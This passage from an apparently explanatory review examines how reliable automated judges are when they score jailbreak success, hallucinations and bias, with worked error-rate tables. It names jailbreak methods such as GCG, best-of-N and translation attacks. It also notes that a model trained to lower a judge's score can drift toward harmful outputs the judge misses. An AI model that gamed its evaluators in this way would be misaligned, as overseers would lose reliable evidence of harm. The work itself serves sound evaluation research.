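Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. No judge is consistently stricter than the others. The classifier found no successes for nested fiction, while Qwen3 found 56 in 150.

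Disagreement alone can't show which judge is right, and the researchers had no full set of human labels. But they read the 50 final answers that one model, Vicuna, gave to the translated requests, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successful attacks, so at least 21 of those 40 verdicts were wrong.

The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Llama 2 refused all 50 unmodified requests when asked once. After 100 attempts at each, refusal matching counted all 50 requests as successes, the classifier counted 80%, and Qwen3 counted 50%. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. Repetition therefore produced some harmful responses, but it also gave the weaker judges more chances to produce false positives. Evaluators need to compare an attack that uses many attempts with the plain request repeated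 just as often. Otherwise, they will credit the attack with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

### Judges that did little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the harshest case against harm judges. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels on outputs from four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The requests came mainly from HarmBench. The researchers sent some unchanged and applied attacks to others, such as GCG, which searches for a suffix that prevents refusal, and best-of-N, which tries variations until one works. The judges included the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge, a model built to judge jailbreaks.

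On answers to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma. Guessing would be right about half the time on a set split evenly between harmful and harmless outputs. A better threshold wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so it could barely rank harmful outputs above harmless ones. The average score of several judges had no clear relation to the human ratings either.

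The researchers also asked whether agreement between judges is a sign that they are right. If *p* is the share of judges that flag an output, their measure of agreement is

agreement = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split gives 0.19. For several kinds of request, the score was close to 1 but the judges were mostly wrong.

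A second test shows that judges share their mistakes. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that every other judge had got wrong. If their errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. A majority vote among such judges can therefore be wrong by a wide margin.

The judge's errors changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after each attack's rate was multiplied by the judge's precision on that attack. An attack that produces many outputs and stops at the first flag is especially likely to stop at a false alarm. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request. If 30% of an attack's flags are correct and the errors are independent, one flag gives a 30% chance that the attack produced real harm,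 and five flags give an 83% chance.

The paper also offers a benchmark of the 41 requests whose outputs were easiest to judge. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 57% or 53% on all requests (the paper gives both figures). Part of this gain is probably luck, because the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. A laboratory that used only these requests would also learn nothing about the kinds of harm that are hard to judge.

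### What the selected sample can show

The researchers labelled only outputs that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, so the 6,642 outputs were not a random sample. This filter removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right, leaving a mixture of harmful outputs and harmless ones that the StrongREJECT judge had wrongly flagged.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a first judge flags 160 of 1,000 outputs, and people find that 80 of the 160 are harmful. A second judge has these results:

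| Outputs | Number | Second judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first judge | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| Not flagged by the first judge | 840 | 820 (98%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

The second judge is right about half the time on the outputs it flags, but 90% of the time across all outputs. The accuracies in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore can't be compared with those from ordinary validation sets. The HarmBench classifier's results fit this explanation, since it was right on about 90% of the answers in Gao's test.

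Mu also found that judges performed much better. The study compared six judges on two sets of human labels. Five consist of instructions for a language model, and Mu ran these on the same version of Qwen so that only the instructions differed. On the first set, JailbreakQR, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best at 92.3%.

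The second set, JailMeter-Eva, is a closer comparison because it leaves out refusals. It has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, 73 of them harmful. A judge that flagged nothing would be right on 78% of them, so accuracy makes every judge here look better than it is. The judges still did far better than chance. JADES was right on 95.2%, and its published figures imply that it caught 67 of the 73 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 of the 257 harmless ones. The weaker JailbreakBench judge caught 55 and wrongly flagged 30. Removing refusals is therefore not enough to reduce judges to guessing. The two studies also used different models and attacks, and mostly different judges, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from selecting flagged outputs.

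Selection also hides misses, as in the partial verification described earlier. The data can't be used to estimate StrongREJECT's sensitivity, and they measure the other judges' sensitivity only on harm that StrongREJECT caught.

These objections defeat the claim that judges in general are no better than a coin flip, but two narrower findings still hold. People judged many flagged outputs harmless, and the proportion differed between attacks. That is enough to change which attack looks strongest, even if judges are excellent at recognising refusals. The corrected ranking is still provisional, because multiplying by precision doesn't add back the harmful outputs that the judge missed.

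This sample also measures how judges perform on outputs that another judge has flagged. The additional judges could hardly tell real successes from false alarms on these outputs, so when an attack success rate is surprising, running a second judge may be much less useful than spending an hour reading the flagged outputs.

### A release check that never failed anything

The same problem occurs outside research. *Catching One in Five* examines an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its developers tested it on simulated conversations of five to nine customer messages, and an LLM judge scored each conversation. Most of the faults were ordinary, such as phantom items in the cart, but some concerned safety. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and asks in the same message to confirm an order.

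To find out what the automated checks missed, an analyst read whole conversations and the agent's actions. The analyst counted a fault as a "pattern" only if it recurred across several conversations, types of order or languages. In one batch, the analyst found nine patterns, of which the automated system had caught two, or 22%. With only nine patterns, the 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the final release check failed none, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

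The paper presents these results as the recall of an LLM judge, but the release check never used the judge's scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The conversation numbering suggests that the batch of 100 includes the smaller batch, so the two captured patterns probably came from a separate log of low scores.

In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. But the judge could score only understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice, and none led to a failed check. Testing the judge alone would have missed this fault. A team can find it by running a few known failures through the whole system and checking whether the final verdict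 changes.

The paper recommends adding the missing categories and letting them fail a conversation. That may be right, but nobody has measured how many of the judge's notes are correct. In a separate exercise, two people independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They agreed on 8, so together they found defects in 16 conversations, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of its conversations. If the defect rate there was also 20%, at most about a third of the notes could be justified, and failing every conversation with a note would block many good ones. The true defect rate may be higher, because most of the annotators' disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked, and both may have missed others.

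### Counting patterns and counting turns

The paper then uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how many defects such a check misses. The formula can't correct the result for the batch with no failures, because the check flagged nothing.

For a check that flags 10% of the agent's turns, the paper's estimate of the true defect rate is 29% to 56%, assuming a sensitivity of about 20% and a specificity of 95% to 100%. Nobody measured the specificity, and the estimate depends heavily on it. At a specificity of 90%, false alarms could account for all the flags, and the estimate would be zero.

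The sensitivity is also a problem because it measures the share of patterns the check catches, while the formula needs the share of faulty turns it flags. Suppose the check catches two of nine patterns. If those two cause 90 of every 100 faulty turns, the check could flag up to 90% of faulty turns, but if they cause only 5 of every 100, it flags at most 5%.

Catching a pattern is also easier than catching a turn, since one detection may be enough. If a fault occurs in 20 turns and the check has a 5% chance of detecting it each time, it has a 64% chance of detecting it at least once. Counting patterns suits a developer who wants a list of things to fix, but correcting a reported rate requires labels for individual turns. The paper acknowledges this mismatch, treats its figures as rough illustrations, and suggests labelling about 200 turns to replace them.

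### A release rule that chooses the wrong model

Suppose a company will release a model only if its judge flags at most 1% of the model's outputs. It tests two models on 100,000 outputs each. Model A writes many warnings that quote dangerous material, and the judge flags some of these by mistake. The judge often misses Model B's harmful answers because of the style they are written in.

| | Model A | Model B |
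|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful outputs | 500 (0.5%) | 1,200 (1.2%) |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 66% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 450 | 792 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 796 | 99 |
| Reported rate of harm | 1.25% | 0.89% |
| Decision | hold back | release |

The company releases the model that is more than twice as harmful and holds back the only one that meets the limit. Testing more outputs wouldn't help, because the error comes from the judge and not from chance.

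The numbers are invented, but the gap in sensitivity is realistic. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that minor changes that didn't affect an output's safety could raise a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points, the same as the gap between 90% and 66%. Deliberate attacks made one judge classify every output as safe. A company that trains its model to lower the judge's score could unintentionally push the model towards harmful outputs that the judge misses.

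The company also cannot fix the decision by measuring the judge's errors on one model and applying them to both. With model A's error rates, the corrected estimate for model B is 0.1%, which makes the more harmful model look even safer.

A safer rule uses human labels from each model. Suppose people label 2,000 random outputs per model, and the company releases a model only if the upper end of the exact 95% interval for its harmful-output rate is below 1%, which allows at most 11 harmful outputs. Model B would pass less than 1% of the time. Model A would pass about 70% of the time, and more labels would raise that chance. Human labelling costs far more than running a judge, but the company could first use the judge to reject clearly bad models and have people label outputs only from the rest.

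### Reading a published harm rate

Developers often publish flag rates in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. A judge's 98% agreement with people is too low to show that a model meets a 1% limit. On any set of outputs, the reported rate can differ from the true one by as much as the share of verdicts on which the judge and the people disagree. If a judge flags 0.9% of outputs and disagrees with people on 2%, the true rate could be as high as 2.9%, because all the disagreements might be misses. The agreement figure is even weaker evidence if the developer measured it on an older model or on a balanced benchmark.

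A reader would learn much more from the four counts in the two-by-two table, taken from a random sample of the new model's own outputs. If the developer labelled only flagged outputs, it should state this in the card.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting attack success rates with the definition of success, the score threshold and the number of attempts allowed. It should be clear whether the rate counts single answers or requests with at least one successful answer. They also advise against using the same model to guide an attack and to score it, as they did with Qwen3-30B in two of their own attacks. An attack guided by a judge can learn to produce whatever that judge flags, including harmless answers it flags by mistake. If the same judge then scores the attack, the success rate will rise even when the answers are no more harmful.

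## Hallucination detectors and the labels they are tested on

People can usually judge whether an answer is harmful by reading it. To judge whether it contains a hallucination, they also have to know the facts or check a source, and checking takes much longer. Many studies therefore use a program to produce the reference labels, and the program's mistakes distort the detector's measured error rates.

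### What each type of detector scores

An entailment checker usually takes one sentence at a time and estimates the probability that the source supports it. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a version with this score for the whole answer:

score = 1 − support for the least supported sentence

If three sentences have support of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the answer scores 0.80. An LLM judge can do the same job by reading the question, answer and evidence and giving a verdict.

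Consistency methods need no source. They assume that a model gives the same answer every time if it knows a fact, and different answers if it is making one up. SelfCheckGPT asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the new answers support or contradict the original. Semantic entropy sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning. In its simplest form, the score is

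entropy = −Σ p × log p

where *p* is the share of samples in each group. Ten samples that all agree give a score of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Probes for hallucination work like the probes for harm described earlier, but they are trained on answers labelled true or false. They take much less compute to run than consistency methods, which have to generate extra answers.

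*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that no type of detector was best everywhere. SAPLMA, a probe, had an AUROC of 0.93 on tool-use tasks with one Llama model and 0.57 on summaries with another.

### Unfaithful answers and untrue ones

"Hallucination" can mean that an answer is unfaithful, because the given source doesn't support it, or that it is factually wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this mistake is faithful but factually wrong, while one that calls water odourless is unfaithful even though it is true.

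A detector's error rates for one meaning don't apply to the other. Suppose a source supports 900 of 1,000 claims, all of them true. Of the other 100 claims, 60 are true and 40 are false. An entailment checker flags 90% of the unsupported claims, whether true or false, and 5% of the supported ones:

| | Detecting unfaithful claims | Detecting false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90 of 100 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
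| False-positive rate | 45 of 900 (5%) | 99 of 960 (10%) |
| Precision | 90 of 135 (67%) | 36 of 135 (27%) |

If the source itself contained errors, sensitivity to false claims would fall too.

The definition of hallucination also affects how models rank. Bao and colleagues separated unwanted hallucinations from questionable ones and from benign ones, which readers might welcome as useful background. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of ten models. Counting all three kinds raised its rate to 84%, and it fell to joint seventh. These rates are high because the researchers chose difficult texts.

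### Labels based on shared words

Many studies label an answer false when it shares too few words with a reference answer. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Studies commonly label answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinations.

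Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris". The texts share one word, which is 1/6 of the reply and all of the reference, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The rule labels this correct answer false. With a one-word reference, it labels every answer of six words or more false. If the reference were "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" would score 0.83 and count as correct.

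*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much such labels distort the evaluation of detectors. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, and ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini each labelled the answers. To compare the two kinds of label, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's "false" labels and 74% of GPT-4o mini's. Each method caught 96% of the answers they considered false. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

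These are average AUROCs for four of the six detectors when the two models answered without examples in their prompts:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Eigenscore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| eRank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

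The largest single drop was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one dataset, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a fall of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the drop by the lower value. The detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. With Llama, however, three of the six detectors had slightly or clearly higher averages under the judge's labels.

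Length explains much of the distortion. Eigenscore and eRank, which both analyse activations, gave longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89. ROUGE tends to label long answers false, so its labels match these detectors' scores even when the answers are true. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing any facts, raised the AUROC under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset.

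Length was also a fairly good detector under the judge's labels, since false answers tended to be longer. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. On Mistral's answers, it beat every other detector except semantic entropy, which scored 0.73. Any new detector should at least beat this baseline, but a company that used length to block answers would block detailed answers that users had asked for.

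Overlap labels also make thresholds unreliable, because they move long correct answers from the clean set to the dirty set. A threshold that flags 1% of such a clean set could flag far more of the correct answers in real traffic.

### Invented errors and natural ones

Natural hallucinations are slow to find and label, so some benchmarks create false answers by swapping answers between questions or telling a model to write false ones. HaluEval, a popular benchmark, uses the second method.

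Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared detectors on HaluEval and on two sets of natural errors with human labels, RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. Their published precision, recall and accuracy imply these false-positive rates:

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each dataset | 0.1% at 99% recall | 9% at 70% | 30% at 77% |
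| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 24% at 87% | 21% at 86% | 29% at 82% |
| SelfCheckGPT using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% at 86% | 73% at 92% | 23% at 73% |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on invented errors and much worse on natural ones, probably because it had learned how a model writes when told to be wrong. The judge had no such training and performed similarly on all three sets. SelfCheckGPT's 73% is partly due to its threshold, which the researchers chose to maximise F1. When a detector ranks answers poorly and errors are uncommon, flagging most answers can give the best F1.

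Natural errors were also harder to find when the sources were long. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found another shortcut. In four of its six datasets, including HaluEval, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. A baseline that only compared the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model answered the same questions freely.

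Their conclusion that no detector does much better than chance on RAGTruth is too strong, since one method reached an AUROC of 0.78 in their own results. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in their test but between 0.70 and 0.78 in OpenHalDet. Li and colleagues had each model write new answers and used GPT-4o mini to label them, which may explain some of the difference.

Sinha used conformal thresholds to compare detectors at a recall of about 95%. A detector that combined text similarity and entailment scores flagged no correct answers when the false answers came from other questions, but it flagged 88% of correct answers on RAGTruth and 100% on HaluEval.

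Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as real, although a model wrote them on request. The result still shows that a detector can fail on invented errors if they stay close to the source's wording. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, caught 67% of HaluEval's hallucinations and flagged 7% of its correct answers. At the same recall, the similarity method flagged about 78% of the correct answers, so the judge was clearly better. GPT-4o mini was not clearly better than the Claude judge in the table, since its Youden's J on HaluEval was 0.60 and the Claude judge's was 0.63.

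FaithBench contains natural errors from ten models current in 2024. No detector's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) exceeded 58%. But Bao and colleagues had chosen summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, then tested some of the same detectors, which made low scores likely. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high when its prompt included examples of hallucinations that people had labelled in FaithBench. With similar examples, GPT-4o rose from 56.3% to 79.5%, so much of the gain seems to come from the human labels rather than a better judge.

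Evidence on the newest models is scarce because they make fewer errors on questions that people can check. *OptArgus* (2026), which studied errors in turning written problems into mathematical optimisation models, had experts label 6,292 outputs from thirteen models. It left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have produced too few errors to study. Rarer errors also lower a detector's precision. If 2% of answers contained an error and the Claude judge kept its TRIVIA+ error rates, only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

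### From claims to whole answers

Many detectors check one claim at a time, but a company often has to decide whether to show the whole answer. If a detector flags an answer whenever it flags any claim, false alarms add up. With a 3% false-positive rate per claim and independent errors, the rates for fully correct answers are:

| Claims in the answer | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
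| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 50 | 78% |

To flag only 3% of correct 20-claim answers, the rate per claim would have to be about 0.15%.

The number of claims depends partly on the program that splits the answer. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) therefore treats splitting as part of the detector. If a new version of the program split the same answer into 40 claims instead of 20, and the false-alarm rate per claim stayed at 3%, the answer's chance of a false alarm would rise from 46% to 70%.

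Sensitivity changes as well. Suppose an answer has 19 true claims and one false claim, which the detector catches 80% of the time. The detector flags the answer 89% of the time, because it sometimes misses the false claim but flags a true one. In those cases, a reviewer who reads only the flagged claim would clear a wrong answer.

Requiring two flagged claims before flagging an answer reduces false alarms on correct 20-claim answers from 46% to 12%. But the detector then flags only 37% of the answers with a single false claim.

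Errors within one answer are rarely independent. If a checker misreads a technical source, it may flag many correct claims about it. The average rate per claim is 3% in each of these cases, but the rate for correct 20-claim answers varies widely:

| Pattern of false alarms | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|
| All claims in an answer get the same verdict | 3% |
| 25.5% per claim in a tenth of answers, 0.5% in the rest | 19% |
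| Independent | 46% |
| Never more than one per answer | 60% |

A claim-level rate therefore can't determine the answer-level rate. A company that blocks whole answers should set its threshold on whole answers:

1. Collect correct answers of the usual length and subject.
2. Score every claim and keep only the highest score in each answer.
3. Set the threshold so that the tolerable share of these highest scores lies at or above it.

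Treating each answer as one item accounts for the dependence among its claims without having to model it, and makes the sample size the number of answers. A thousand claims from 50 answers count as 50 items, so even if the detector flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could be about 6%. If the service produces both short and long answers, the company needs to check the rate for each. A claim-level threshold is right when the company only marks doubtful claims for the reader. Conformal factuality deletes claims, but it sets its threshold on whole answers because its guarantee covers the whole answer.

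Labelling errors add up in the same way. For TRIVIA+, people labelled each sentence, and each answer took the worst label given to any of its sentences. If labellers wrongly rejected 1% of supported sentences, and these errors were independent across sentences, 18% of fully supported 20-sentence answers would be labelled unfaithful.

Detectors that highlight doubtful words are also hard to score, because people mark different stretches of text for the same error. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's highlights with the majority view of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 for overlapping characters but only 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. A detector with a low exact-match score may therefore still be finding the right errors.

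### Mistakes repeated in every sample

Consistency methods miss wrong answers that a model gives consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on four open models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy gives such an error a score close to zero, the same as for a fact the model knows well.

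| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Probe, tested on the dataset it was trained on | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

The semantic entropy result follows almost from the definition, but the probes also did worse on these errors. Adding a second model helped because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

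Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this also holds for newer models, the remaining errors will be increasingly hard for consistency methods to detect.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested persistence differently, by rewording each question. They used two models to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the uncertainty-based detectors missed 50% of the errors where the model stayed wrong and confident under every wording, and 36% of the errors that some rewording fixed. The persistent errors were only 4% of all errors, and miss rates varied greatly between detectors. Without the invitation, the detectors missed about a third of each group.

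The researchers argue that an admission of uncertainty shouldn't count as a hallucination, since it warns the reader. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, while OpenHalDet leaves them out. A detector that recognises "I don't know" will look better under the first rule, even though flagging that answer gives the reader no new information.

Self-consistent errors also undermine corrected rates. Suppose a detector flags 80% of varying errors, but only 5% of self-consistent errors and 5% of correct answers. A company measures its sensitivity on an old model and uses that to correct the reported rate for a new one:

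| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with varying errors | 12% | 2% |
| Answers with self-consistent errors | 4% | 4% |
| True error rate | 16% | 6% |
| Detector's sensitivity | 61% | 30% |
| Reported rate | 14% | 6.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate with the old sensitivity | 16% | 2.7% |

The estimate for the new model is less than half the true rate because the errors that disappeared were the ones the detector could catch. Measuring the false-positive rate again wouldn't reveal the problem, since that rate hasn't changed. The company needs to label some of the new model's answers, including unflagged ones. Where a reliable source exists, the company can also add an entailment checker or a judge that is given evidence, either of which can catch a false claim however often the model repeats it.

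## Bias detectors and unequal error rates between groups

Labelers can usually check whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with the source text, but they have no comparable reference for judging whether a joke is demeaning or an answer leans to the left. Bias detectors therefore depend even more on who wrote the labels.

Any detector, including one built to flag biased or toxic text, can make more mistakes on text by or about one group than another. If a toxicity scorer raises more false alarms on text about gay people, a language model that writes about everyone in the same way will appear hostile to gay people.

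### What each type of bias detector measures

The best-known toxicity scorer is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators apply the label when only one of those conditions held. The labels treated as ground truth therefore cover a broader category than the published definition.

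Polite text can also express prejudice. Regard classifiers rate whether a text portrays a group positively, neutrally or negatively, and stereotype classifiers check whether it attributes fixed traits to a group. For both, the ground truth is the annotators' judgment. A language model can do the same job from written instructions. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), an LLM judge rates a model's explanation of its answer from 0 (neutral) to 5 (extremely biased). The judge also receives the correct answer to the question, but the degree of bias is still subjective.

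Political bias is even harder to measure. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a grader that checks answers to about 500 questions for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or presenting an opinion as the model's own. OpenAI tested the grader on reference answers written to its own standard of objectivity, and even those scored above zero for bias. The company estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias, but it doesn't report the grader's sensitivity, so outsiders can't tell how many biased responses the grader missed.

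*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compares responses to opposite requests, such as essays arguing for each party's health policy, so it doesn't need a perfectly neutral reference answer. It reports that two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed. Human raters in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and equal treatment isn't obviously right when the evidence favours one side.

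Graders can agree and still be wrong. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three LLM judges a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced response. The judges generally agreed closely, but they placed the balanced response left of centre. One response is too few to show whether the judges or the response's writer misjudged the centre. High overall agreement can also hide disagreement on a particular topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), stance scores from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 correlated at 0.92 across all topics but only 0.40 on gun control.

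Comparing the judges with people is more informative. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between the average scores of three LLM judges and those of three people. The comparison used 100 responses from the condition where the judges agreed least, so the figure is probably pessimistic. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which looks for favouritism between countries, includes a test that other studies could copy. Hiding the countries' names from the judge changed its scores little, which is some evidence that the judge itself wasn't favouring particular countries.

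### Identity terms and dialect

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Words for some groups appeared unusually often in the abusive comments used for training, so the model had learned to treat those words as signs of abuse. The researchers proposed testing for this with artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term.

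A year later, Sap and colleagues showed that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem was in the training labels. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive.

The accuracy of a group's measured error rates depends on how well the annotators know the way that group speaks. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 6% of the harmless posts in a dialect as offensive, and a detector trained on their labels flags exactly those posts. Measured against those labels, the detector's false-positive rate is zero, although its true rate is 6%.

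Error rates still vary by dialect in newer systems. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that SpanEmo, an emotion classifier, had a false-positive rate of 25% on text with few features of African American English and 60% on text with many.

### Recent measurements by group and language

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models on HateCheck, a set of short hateful and harmless sentences. They used 325 hateful sentences that exist in seven versions, identical except for the group they name. They took the miss rate for each group and subtracted the average miss rate for the other six.

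All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had no clear gap. Hy4's explanations described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the version about trans people as hate speech.

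Changes in meaning from swapping the group can explain at most part of Hy4's gap. "Women like you" may single out one person more naturally than "trans people like you" does, but Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening". Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

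GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On sentences that were identical apart from the group named, the excess was only 3.6 points. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, so much of the raw gap came from the choice of test sentences. The gap still matters because GLM would block posts by people who use reclaimed slurs among themselves.

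Differences between languages can be much larger. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open detectors in eleven languages on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and on hateful sentences without slurs or insults. These are some of the results for two guard models:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
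|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models raise the fewest false alarms in Hindi but also miss the most hateful sentences in that language, so false alarms alone are a misleading measure of how well they serve Hindi speakers. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard missed fewer hateful sentences in English than the smallest version did, but more in Arabic and Hindi.

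These error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary traffic because the harmless sentences are meant to resemble harmful ones. The test also differed from the guard models' intended task, which is screening chatbot conversations. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells its own harm detection, so they have a reason to want current methods to look bad, but they used public models and test sentences.

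Some gap between the best and worst group will appear even if a detector treats every group equally. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10%, and each has 100 test items, the best and worst measured rates will differ by 9.2 points on average. They shuffled the results between languages to see how large a gap chance would produce. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, compared with 11.6 expected by chance, so it is no evidence of unequal treatment. The gap in misses was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. A test needs about 200 items per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 20% instead of 10%, and about 800 if that group's rate is 15%.

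### How false alarms create a gap between groups

Suppose a laboratory has a model write about two groups, A and B, and uses a detector to count hostile outputs. For each group, 5% of the outputs are actually hostile, and the detector catches 90% of them. But it also flags 2% of the harmless outputs about group A and 6% about group B, perhaps because B's name is common in the abusive text in the detector's training data.

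| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile outputs flagged, as a share of all outputs | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Harmless outputs flagged, as a share of all outputs | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Reported rate | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 2.8% | 7.2% |

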